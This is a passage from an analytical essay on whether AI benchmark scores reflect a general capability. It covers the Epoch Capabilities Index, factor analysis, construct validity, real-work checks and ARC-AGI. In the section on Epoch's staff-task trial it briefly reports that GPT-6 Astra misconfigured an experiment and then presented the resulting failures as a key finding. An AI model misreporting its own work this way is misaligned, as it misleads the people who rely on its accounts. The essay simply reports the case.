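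Models can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than their capability predicts. On a long test, this usually causes more error than chance variation within the test. MMLU, a general knowledge test, has 15,908 questions, and if they were independent, chance would give a score of 50 per cent a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. The new method estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark to allow for the differences between models' scores and what their capability predicts.

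The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* combines a benchmark's noise with its difficulty and slope to find how precisely a score on it determines a model's ECI. The calculation is short. Let μ be the expected score and σ the noise at the midpoint of the curve. In Epoch AI's equations, scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), and the curve rises by αμ(1 − μ) for each point of capability. Dividing the scatter by the rise converts it into ECI points:

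uncertainty = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and an assumed σ of 0.1, the uncertainty is about 2 points for a model that scores 50 per cent, 4 points at 95 per cent and 10 points at 99 per cent. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore little help in telling which of them is best. This is presumably why Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

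Perfect scores cause a further difficulty, since the equation never reaches exactly 100 per cent. Epoch AI lowers any score above 99.9 per cent to 99.9 before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They might, because on ARC-AGI's curve a model expected to score 99.9 per cent is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99 per cent is only 22 points above it. The model's other scores limit the effect, but a perfect score doesn't show which of the two figures is more accurate.

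The intervals also don't reflect uncertainty about which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, although the underlying answers would be the same. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. Epoch AI adds that developers may report only their flattering results, so it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards.

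Despite these problems, one number per model predicts scores fairly well. In the original least-squares version, predictions explained on average 71 per cent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The method estimated capability from these same scores, so the percentages measure how well one number per model summarises existing results. Scores on a new benchmark could be harder to predict.

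Ho and colleagues also compared capability with a measure from outside the table, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. In that test, capability explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is useful convergent evidence, but we would expect some agreement anyway because time horizons and benchmark scores have both risen with release date.

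### From Spearman to principal components

Item response theory in this form assumes that one number describes each model. An older method measures how much of the variation in scores one number can account for. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single variable, g, influenced all the scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies this analysis to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

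Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. This sum is the first component. The share of the variation that it explains depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are K tests, all scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at r, the total variance is K and the first component has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, so

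share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With five tests, a correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 60 per cent, and 0.9 gives 92 per cent. If the tests did not correlate at all, the share would still be 20 per cent, so readers need to know the number of tests to interpret the share.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it accounts only for the correlations between tests. It models each score as a multiple of a common factor plus a remainder specific to that test. In the example with five tests that correlate at 0.5, the common factor would explain 50 per cent of the variance. The first principal component explains 60 per cent because it also includes part of the remainders. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

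In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90 per cent across 19 AI models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Krakauer also reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In the data behind the ECI, the first component accounted for about half the variance, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. All these analyses found a strong common pattern, but the shares vary too much to be estimates of one fixed property of AI.

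### Why the shares differ

The choice of models alone can produce a range this wide. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a test-specific remainder whose variance is 1. If the sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones, so that general strength has a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the sample contains only leading models and the variance of general strength is 1, the same tests correlate at 0.5. With five tests, the first principal component's share of the variance falls from 92 to 60 per cent, although the tests and the way models work are unchanged.

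Samples of models released over many years contain this kind of spread in ability, because later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and cautioned that such figures depend heavily on the range of release dates. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Another of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

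Krakauer reduced the effect of time by analysing separate periods, using four benchmarks:

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the drop to 64 per cent to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

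The choice of tests matters too. Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of written questions and short programming problems, which probably draw on similar strengths. The ECI data also include tests in which models operate a computer, play games or interpret video. Epoch AI found a second component in those data, though it barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer-based tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, a difference that a single score hides. The five highest scorers on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

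Missing scores can also raise or lower the share. Krakauer kept only the 19 of 39 models with complete results, and those may be unusually prominent models that developers tested on the standard benchmarks of the time. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Such an average leaves out whatever is unusual about the model itself, so filling many gaps this way may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

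Larger samples of models help less than their size suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many were modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contained fewer than 4,000 independent observations. But the leaderboard provided answers to individual questions, which let the researchers compare several possible structures behind the scores.

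A structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks predicted held-back answers better than a general factor alone. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 95 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the general factor. Six separate factors with no general factor also reached 95 per cent, but they reproduced the correlations between questions less well than the combined structure. Every structure tested left some correlations unexplained, which suggests that the leaderboard scores reflect more than general capability, benchmark-specific skill and random noise.

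Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistently performance rises with model size across different architectures, contributors and kinds of further training. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, raw benchmark scores reached 0.53 and the general factor reached 0.97. A general score can therefore be highly reliable, at least on one leaderboard. This does not establish its validity, because the score could reflect a general ability or only developers' habit of improving many skills at once.

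### Defining general capability in advance

Item response theory and principal component analysis both derive the general score from whatever models and benchmarks are available. Some researchers instead define general capability first and then measure how much of it a system has.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the most ambitious definition of this kind. They describe an agent, π, that acts in an environment, μ, and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

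Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent gets a high score if it does well across a very wide range of environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

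Nobody can compute this number, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K itself is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can determine whether all of those will ever finish running. The measure also depends on the programming language. If a different language shortens the program for some environment by 10 bits, the weight of that environment rises 1,024-fold. The formula states precisely what one might mean by general intelligence, but any practical test has to replace it with a limited sample of environments, and the choice of sample becomes part of the definition.

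In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use humans as the reference point instead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

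"A Definition of AGI" derives ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both scored close to zero on storing long-term memories.

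A total of this kind is easier to interpret than an ECI of 150, and it does not shift when new models appear, but the researchers chose the list and the equal weights. Factor analyses show which abilities vary together among people, and the groupings may differ in AI systems. Strengths can also make up for weaknesses in the total, so a system that scored zero on storing long-term memories could still reach 90 per cent. Each ability also still needs a test, which raises the usual questions about reliability and validity.

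A fixed definition has one advantage over the statistical methods, because it can show when every model lacks an ability. If all models scored zero on a memory test, principal component analysis would leave the test out, since it would account for none of the differences between them. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, every model would lose ten percentage points.

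## Whether the general score reflects a general ability

A single number summarises a model's benchmark scores well, but this could have more than one explanation. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g in the study of human intelligence. Psychometric g is a statistical pattern, the first principal component of a set of test scores. Psychological g is a single mental capacity that makes the scores rise and fall together. Several theories of intelligence accept psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists.

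Godfrey Thomson proposed one such theory in 1916. Suppose a mind has 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws equally on a random half of them. Two tests then share about 25 of their 50 skills, so they correlate at about 0.5. Nobody in this example has a general ability, but with five such tests the first component still accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance, which is at the top of the usual range for human test batteries.

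Epoch AI frames the question for AI as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take completely separate work to improve, and developers do that work because customers want all of them.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not they reflect a general ability, and the history of AI contains examples of both cases. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else. Language models trained only to predict the next word of web text later beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

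The difference matters when a general score is used to predict how a model will do on something new. In the deep world, a high score is a good reason to expect the model to handle a task that nobody trained it for, but in the contingent world that is true only if the task resembles ones that developers have already worked to make models better at.

### Rival explanations

Developers' effort isn't the only alternative to a general ability. Each explanation leads to a different expectation:

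| Explanation of the strong factor | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Better models also do better at unusual tasks that nobody trained them for |
| Model size | Different tests correlate much less among models of equal size |
| Passage of time | Different tests correlate much less among models released together |
| Shared training data | The factor is weaker among models that learned from different data |
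| Developers improving everything at once | Abilities that developers neglect fall behind |

Several of these could be true together. Greater size may give models more general ability, and the newest models have often been larger than their predecessors.

Krakauer points out that some of these problems don't arise with human test-takers. Developers build each model to improve on the last one and optimise it for benchmarks they already know, whereas nobody designed people to beat earlier test-takers. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. It is especially hard to test whether this overlap explains the general score, because outsiders don't know what text the leading models were trained on.

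### Model size

Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines how size affects factor models, which psychologists use to explain test scores by hidden capabilities and random error. Factor models have no term for size. This isn't a problem when the test-takers are people, but a language model's size predicts its scores so strongly that the main hidden capability becomes an estimate of the number of parameters.

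Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 across many models, and each correlates at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between the tests among models of equal size is

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

Most of the apparent agreement between the tests came from comparing small models with large ones.

Computer scientists instead predict scores from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. Kearns objects that this method ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks it was given. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences a few capabilities and these produce the scores, with some error.

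Kearns fitted all three models to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structured model did better than the factor models on measures of fit that reward simplicity, and it had no dominant factor standing in for language model size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

This casts doubt on one piece of evidence for the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that the factor on the same leaderboard rose with model size almost without exception. We would expect this if the factor reliably measured ability, but equally if it mostly measured size.

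Kearns's result undermines the use of the general factor as evidence of something beyond model size, but it doesn't show that large models lack a general ability. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 16, a general factor in test scores would largely track age, but older children are also more able. Nobody outside the companies can easily repeat the analysis on the leading commercial models, because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

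### Release date

If the passage of time explained the general factor, the factor should be weaker among models released close together. This seems to be the case in Krakauer's analysis by period, where the first component's share of the variance falls from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent from September 2024. Krakauer interprets the change as a split between models that excel at long chains of reasoning and those that excel at recalling a wide range of facts.

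But the earlier period has only eight models and the later one four. By the standard approximation, a single correlation of 0.90 across eight models, as in the earlier period, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. A single correlation of 0.43 across four models, the average in the later period, has an interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. The figures are therefore compatible with a large drop, no change or even a rise.

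A test can also stop correlating with others simply because the best models are approaching full marks on it, so the remaining differences between them are small and largely due to chance. Krakauer recognises this problem, which makes it hard to compare periods using the same four tests.

Desai and colleagues offer better evidence on the same question, from 53 models. For pairs of benchmarks, they tried to predict held-back answers, first assuming that each model has one ability for both benchmarks and then that it has a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by how often the prediction ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, assuming separate abilities should give noticeably better predictions.

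Treating the two abilities as separate improved this measure by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning and knowledge were no easier to tell apart than two reasoning tests. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 when the researchers paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of refusing harmless ones.

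Desai and colleagues then repeated their analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, and the findings held in both groups. The passage of time is therefore unlikely to explain all of the shared pattern, and the pattern did not obviously end when reasoning models arrived. Model size might still explain it, because the sample included both very small and very large models.

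### Signs of separate abilities

Epoch AI treats the second component in its own data, on which Claude models score highest, as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks on a computer. If a single ability governed both these skills and advanced mathematics, one might have expected the models to be exceptional at mathematics without further investment, but they were not. Epoch AI gives this little weight because the component is only borderline significant.

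The weakness in mathematics didn't last. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 87 per cent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 88 per cent on the fourth. These scores could have come from an increase in general ability or from direct work on mathematics.

Leading models are still stronger in some subjects than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into separate scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software engineering, at 167. These differences are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so one number still describes the models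 roughly, but it doesn't show which of the two is better at software engineering.

For the same reason, the choice of tests can determine which leading model comes first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its general index twice within about a week in 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 under the old set of tests. The company then added new tests and dropped one that models had nearly solved, after which Fable 5.1 led by only 57 to 55. Three days later it added tests of command-line work and office automation, and the two models tied at 53.

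Krakauer notes that in humans, general factors from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95. The revisions at Artificial Analysis don't show that AI is different in this respect, because even two indices that correlate at 0.95 across all models can rank two closely matched models in opposite orders.

Ilić and Gignac also found a strong general factor but interpreted it differently. Krakauer reports that they called it "artificial general achievement" because it resembled crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skill. They found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Similarly, a school-leaver with top marks in every subject may be brilliant or may have had excellent teaching in all of them, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. Their study dates from 2024, so its finding about fluid intelligence may not apply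 to later models.

Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and is absent from the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get the most attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

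Developers have spent heavily on training material for particular industries. This seems to fit the view that high scores across fields come from separate training rather than a general ability, although industry-specific training might also generalise well. If it doesn't, progress can still be broad, but developers will have to pay for each improvement separately.

### What the tests were meant to measure

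The way people make benchmarks may contribute to the general factor. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 43 per cent reused material from existing benchmarks, and 31 per cent used language models to generate at least some of their questions. Tests that share material tend to correlate even if their labels differ, much like Thomson's tests that shared skills.

A shared scoring method has a similar effect. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate from whether they tested the same concept and whether they used the same format. Sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

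Most of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered little to separate these effects from real ability. Only 35 per cent compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

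*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should start with a theory of the construct. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, links a construct to other constructs and to observable things. The links give the construct its meaning, and researchers test a measure by checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

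Freiesleben takes the network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which links reasoning to other broad abilities, such as working memory, and to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. A researcher would first draw up this structure, then write tests for each task, and then combine the results into a reasoning score. A benchmark made only of number sequences would leave out most of the construct.

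One of the two main alternatives is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark. The other is the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, under which validity depends on whether evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in defining reasoning.

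Borsboom objects to the network view because few psychological terms have enough known links to identify them uniquely. Freiesleben answers that researchers can give a language model far more tests than any human would take, so they can build much richer networks. But Freiesleben acknowledges a harder problem, which is that the links come from humans and may not hold in machines.

The network view lets people speak of general capability without deciding whether any single thing in the model corresponds to it. That is enough for predicting some scores from others, but a developer who wants to know whether training on code will improve legal work needs more, because that is a causal question and the answer depends on which of Epoch AI's scenarios is true.

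### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) would drop the idea of a hidden ability. They separate three assumptions behind calling models intelligent. Generality is the aim of doing well across many tasks, stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and realism is the belief that a hidden trait called intelligence explains success. They want to keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks.

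In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One designs only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no single quantity serves all three sports. The third trains for average performance across all three sports and succeeds.

The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait. It doesn't show that no such trait exists, because the failure of "athletic intelligence" is a premise of the story. The successful engineer also knew all three sports beforehand, whereas with AI someone has to choose the distribution Q, and a different choice can put a different model first, as it did at Artificial Analysis.

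Dhar and colleagues accept that an average score alone is not enough, since one model may fail at trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only at the hardest. They therefore plot success against task difficulty and define generality as 1/S, where S measures how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale.

Taken alone, this measure can give a more capable model a lower generality score. A model that solves every task up to difficulty H, and nothing harder, has S² = H³/12. If H doubles, the model solves everything it solved before and many harder tasks too, yet its generality falls by a factor of about 2.8. The measure makes sense only alongside another that records the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve.

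### Checks against real work

People who use a general score mostly want to know what a model can do outside the tests. General scores are often compared with the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores agree closely with it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this agreement is independent support for the scores. It argues that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks, so a graph of one is essentially a graph of the other with a different vertical axis. An apparent acceleration in both measures in 2024 might then come from a flaw they share.

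The Remote Labor Index, a more distant check, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the index is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared.

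Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the freelance projects, about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5, which completed 6.3 per cent. Yet ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only one point on the ECI. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, going from 6.3 to 15.8 per cent requires α(C − D) to rise by about 1.0, which would take about five ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. Part of the discrepancy may be because the freelance test used GPT-5.5 and not the Pro version.

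A later comparison fits the index better. In Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model scores 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 per cent. This is again a difference of about 1.0 on the curve, but the published ECI scores, 174 and 166, are eight points apart. That implies a slope of about 0.12, which is normal for a benchmark in the ECI.

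Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The two models' ECI scores were only two points apart, so their equal results agree with the index.

A score of 65 per cent does not mean that a model can take over 65 per cent of the work. According to Hong and colleagues, an employee who submitted any of these results would have had to revise it or start again. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

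The index matched the results less closely in the next round. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two nearly tied on the ECI. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a similar gap from the users' side, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback on the model was negative. This is one commentator's impression. Misreading a request would do more damage in open-ended work than in a benchmark with precise instructions.

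Results on one employer's tasks can't show how well the ECI predicts performance at work in general, and a gap between two models is weak evidence about a correlation across hundreds. We should expect the index to predict worst among the leading models, because their general scores hardly differ and most of the remaining differences between them come from their particular strengths. A buyer can probably learn something about real work from a 20-point difference between generations, but probably very little from a difference of one or two points. When scores are that close, a trial on the buyer's own tasks would be more useful.

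Even a good trial supports only a limited conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a law firm that relies on a chain of evidence. A model scores well on a benchmark, a product contains that model, lawyers check the product's writing, and the firm expects to save money without harming clients. A study of the benchmark and a study of the checked documents may each be sound, but together they establish the chain only if the first study's result supports a premise of the second.

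Here the benchmark may have supplied the legal texts, while the product has to find them. The study of checked documents may then be good evidence for using the product, but that evidence does not depend on the benchmark score. Reynolds gives a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

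### Capability has no natural unit

Even if the general score measures a single ability, it might not show how much more capable one model is than another. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature whether it starts at 10 degrees or 50. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that the distances between ECI scores come from the choice of curve.

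The ECI's equation shows why. Take a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D, and define new quantities c = e^(C/10) and d = e^(D/10). The old equation then becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (d/c)^(10α)).

This gives the same prediction as before for every model on every benchmark, so no set of scores could favour one version over the other. But the two versions give very different pictures of progress:

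| Model | Capability as C | Capability as c, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 7.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 81 |

The two steps are of similar size when measured by C, but when measured by c, the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is more than eleven times as large as the one before it. Two people may therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether AI is improving steadily or exploding.

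Time horizons don't solve the problem, because a model that can do two-hour tasks need not be twice as capable as one that can do one-hour tasks. If capability did rise in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, according to the essay.

No such change of scale alters the order of the models, since a model with a higher C also has a higher c. Ranks alone are enough to tell which of two models is ahead, or to check whether two tests rank models in the same order. They also preserve most of what a graph of the ECI shows, because the scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks.

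Ranks can't show how fast capability is rising. Releasing one greatly improved model moves the top rank up by one, while releasing the same improvement in 100 small steps moves it up by 100. According to the essay, the ECI carries a related risk because designers choose new benchmarks that distinguish between current models, and a change in how they choose could bend the curve without any change in the models.

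Order and dates together can show how far one developer is behind another in time. If one developer's model reaches a certain position in March and another's passes it in September, the second developer was six months behind. This comparison needs no unit of capability, because months have a fixed length. The share of freelance projects that a client would accept is also meaningful by itself, as long as nobody reads it as a share of general ability.

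But anyone who ranks models by general capability still assumes that there is a single order. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering, so which counts as more capable depends on how the subjects are weighted. Only a model that is ahead in every subject ranks first regardless of the weights.

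## Measuring adaptability

A model can become very good at a task without becoming any better at learning new ones. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system almost any amount of skill at a fixed task by writing their own knowledge into it or training it on enough examples. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human and still have to start from nothing when the rules change. Its record at Go is therefore poor evidence of how well it would learn another game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to what most people mean by adaptability.

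### Chollet's definition

For one task and one course of training, the central quantity in the definition is

GD / (P + E).

Each term is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. P stands for priors, the share of that information the system contains before it starts. E stands for experience, the relevant new information it receives while learning. Information the system fails to absorb counts again when it recurs, so slow learners have a larger E. GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. The full definition weights each task by its value and the required skill, then averages over tasks and possible courses of training.

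Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, with GD at 0.6 and E at 0.7 for both. One starts with 0.3 of the solution, so it scores 0.6/(0.3 + 0.7), or 0.6. The other starts with 0.8 because its developer trained it on similar games, so it scores 0.6/(0.8 + 0.7), or 0.4. Under this definition, the second system scores lower because it started with more of the solution. If the training examples already determine a complete solution, GD is zero, so a system scores zero even if it succeeds.

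Nobody can calculate these terms, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which are uncomputable for the same reason as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Chollet offered a practical test instead, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

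ARC-AGI-1 is designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant, but it measures neither. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so a model that has never seen such a puzzle can get the same score as one that has practised on a million of them, although their intelligence would differ greatly under Chollet's definition.

Psychologists also have trouble measuring adaptability in people. Some ask supervisors to rate how well employees handle emergencies, new technologies or unfamiliar cultures. These are among the eight kinds of adaptive performance that Elaine Pulakos and colleagues identified in 2000. Others teach people a task, then change its rules without warning. In a 2000 experiment of this type by Jeffrey LePine and colleagues, general cognitive ability predicted performance better after the change than before it. Personality is a weaker predictor. A 2014 meta-analysis by Jason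 Huang and colleagues found only modest correlations between personality traits and adaptive performance at work.

### How developers learned to train for the puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for longer than most benchmarks. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o four years later, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, Chollet called the result a step-function increase in the ability to adapt to new tasks.

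A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People need about five minutes for one of its puzzles, up from 30 seconds for the older ones. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24 per cent of the puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, believes that preparation explains part of this progress. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare a model without seeing the private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the successful reasoning and repeats this millions of times. Eventually the practice puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that a new puzzle closely resembles some that the model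 has trained on. In Chollet's terms, the model now has more priors and faces less generalisation difficulty, but the score reflects only its higher success rate.

The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor this colour code, yet the model used the code correctly in its reasoning. This is strong evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that material, or whether Google included it deliberately.

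### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026. It replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it.

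The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones and each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but let some opening levels be easier.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and another 55 for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

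### How the score works

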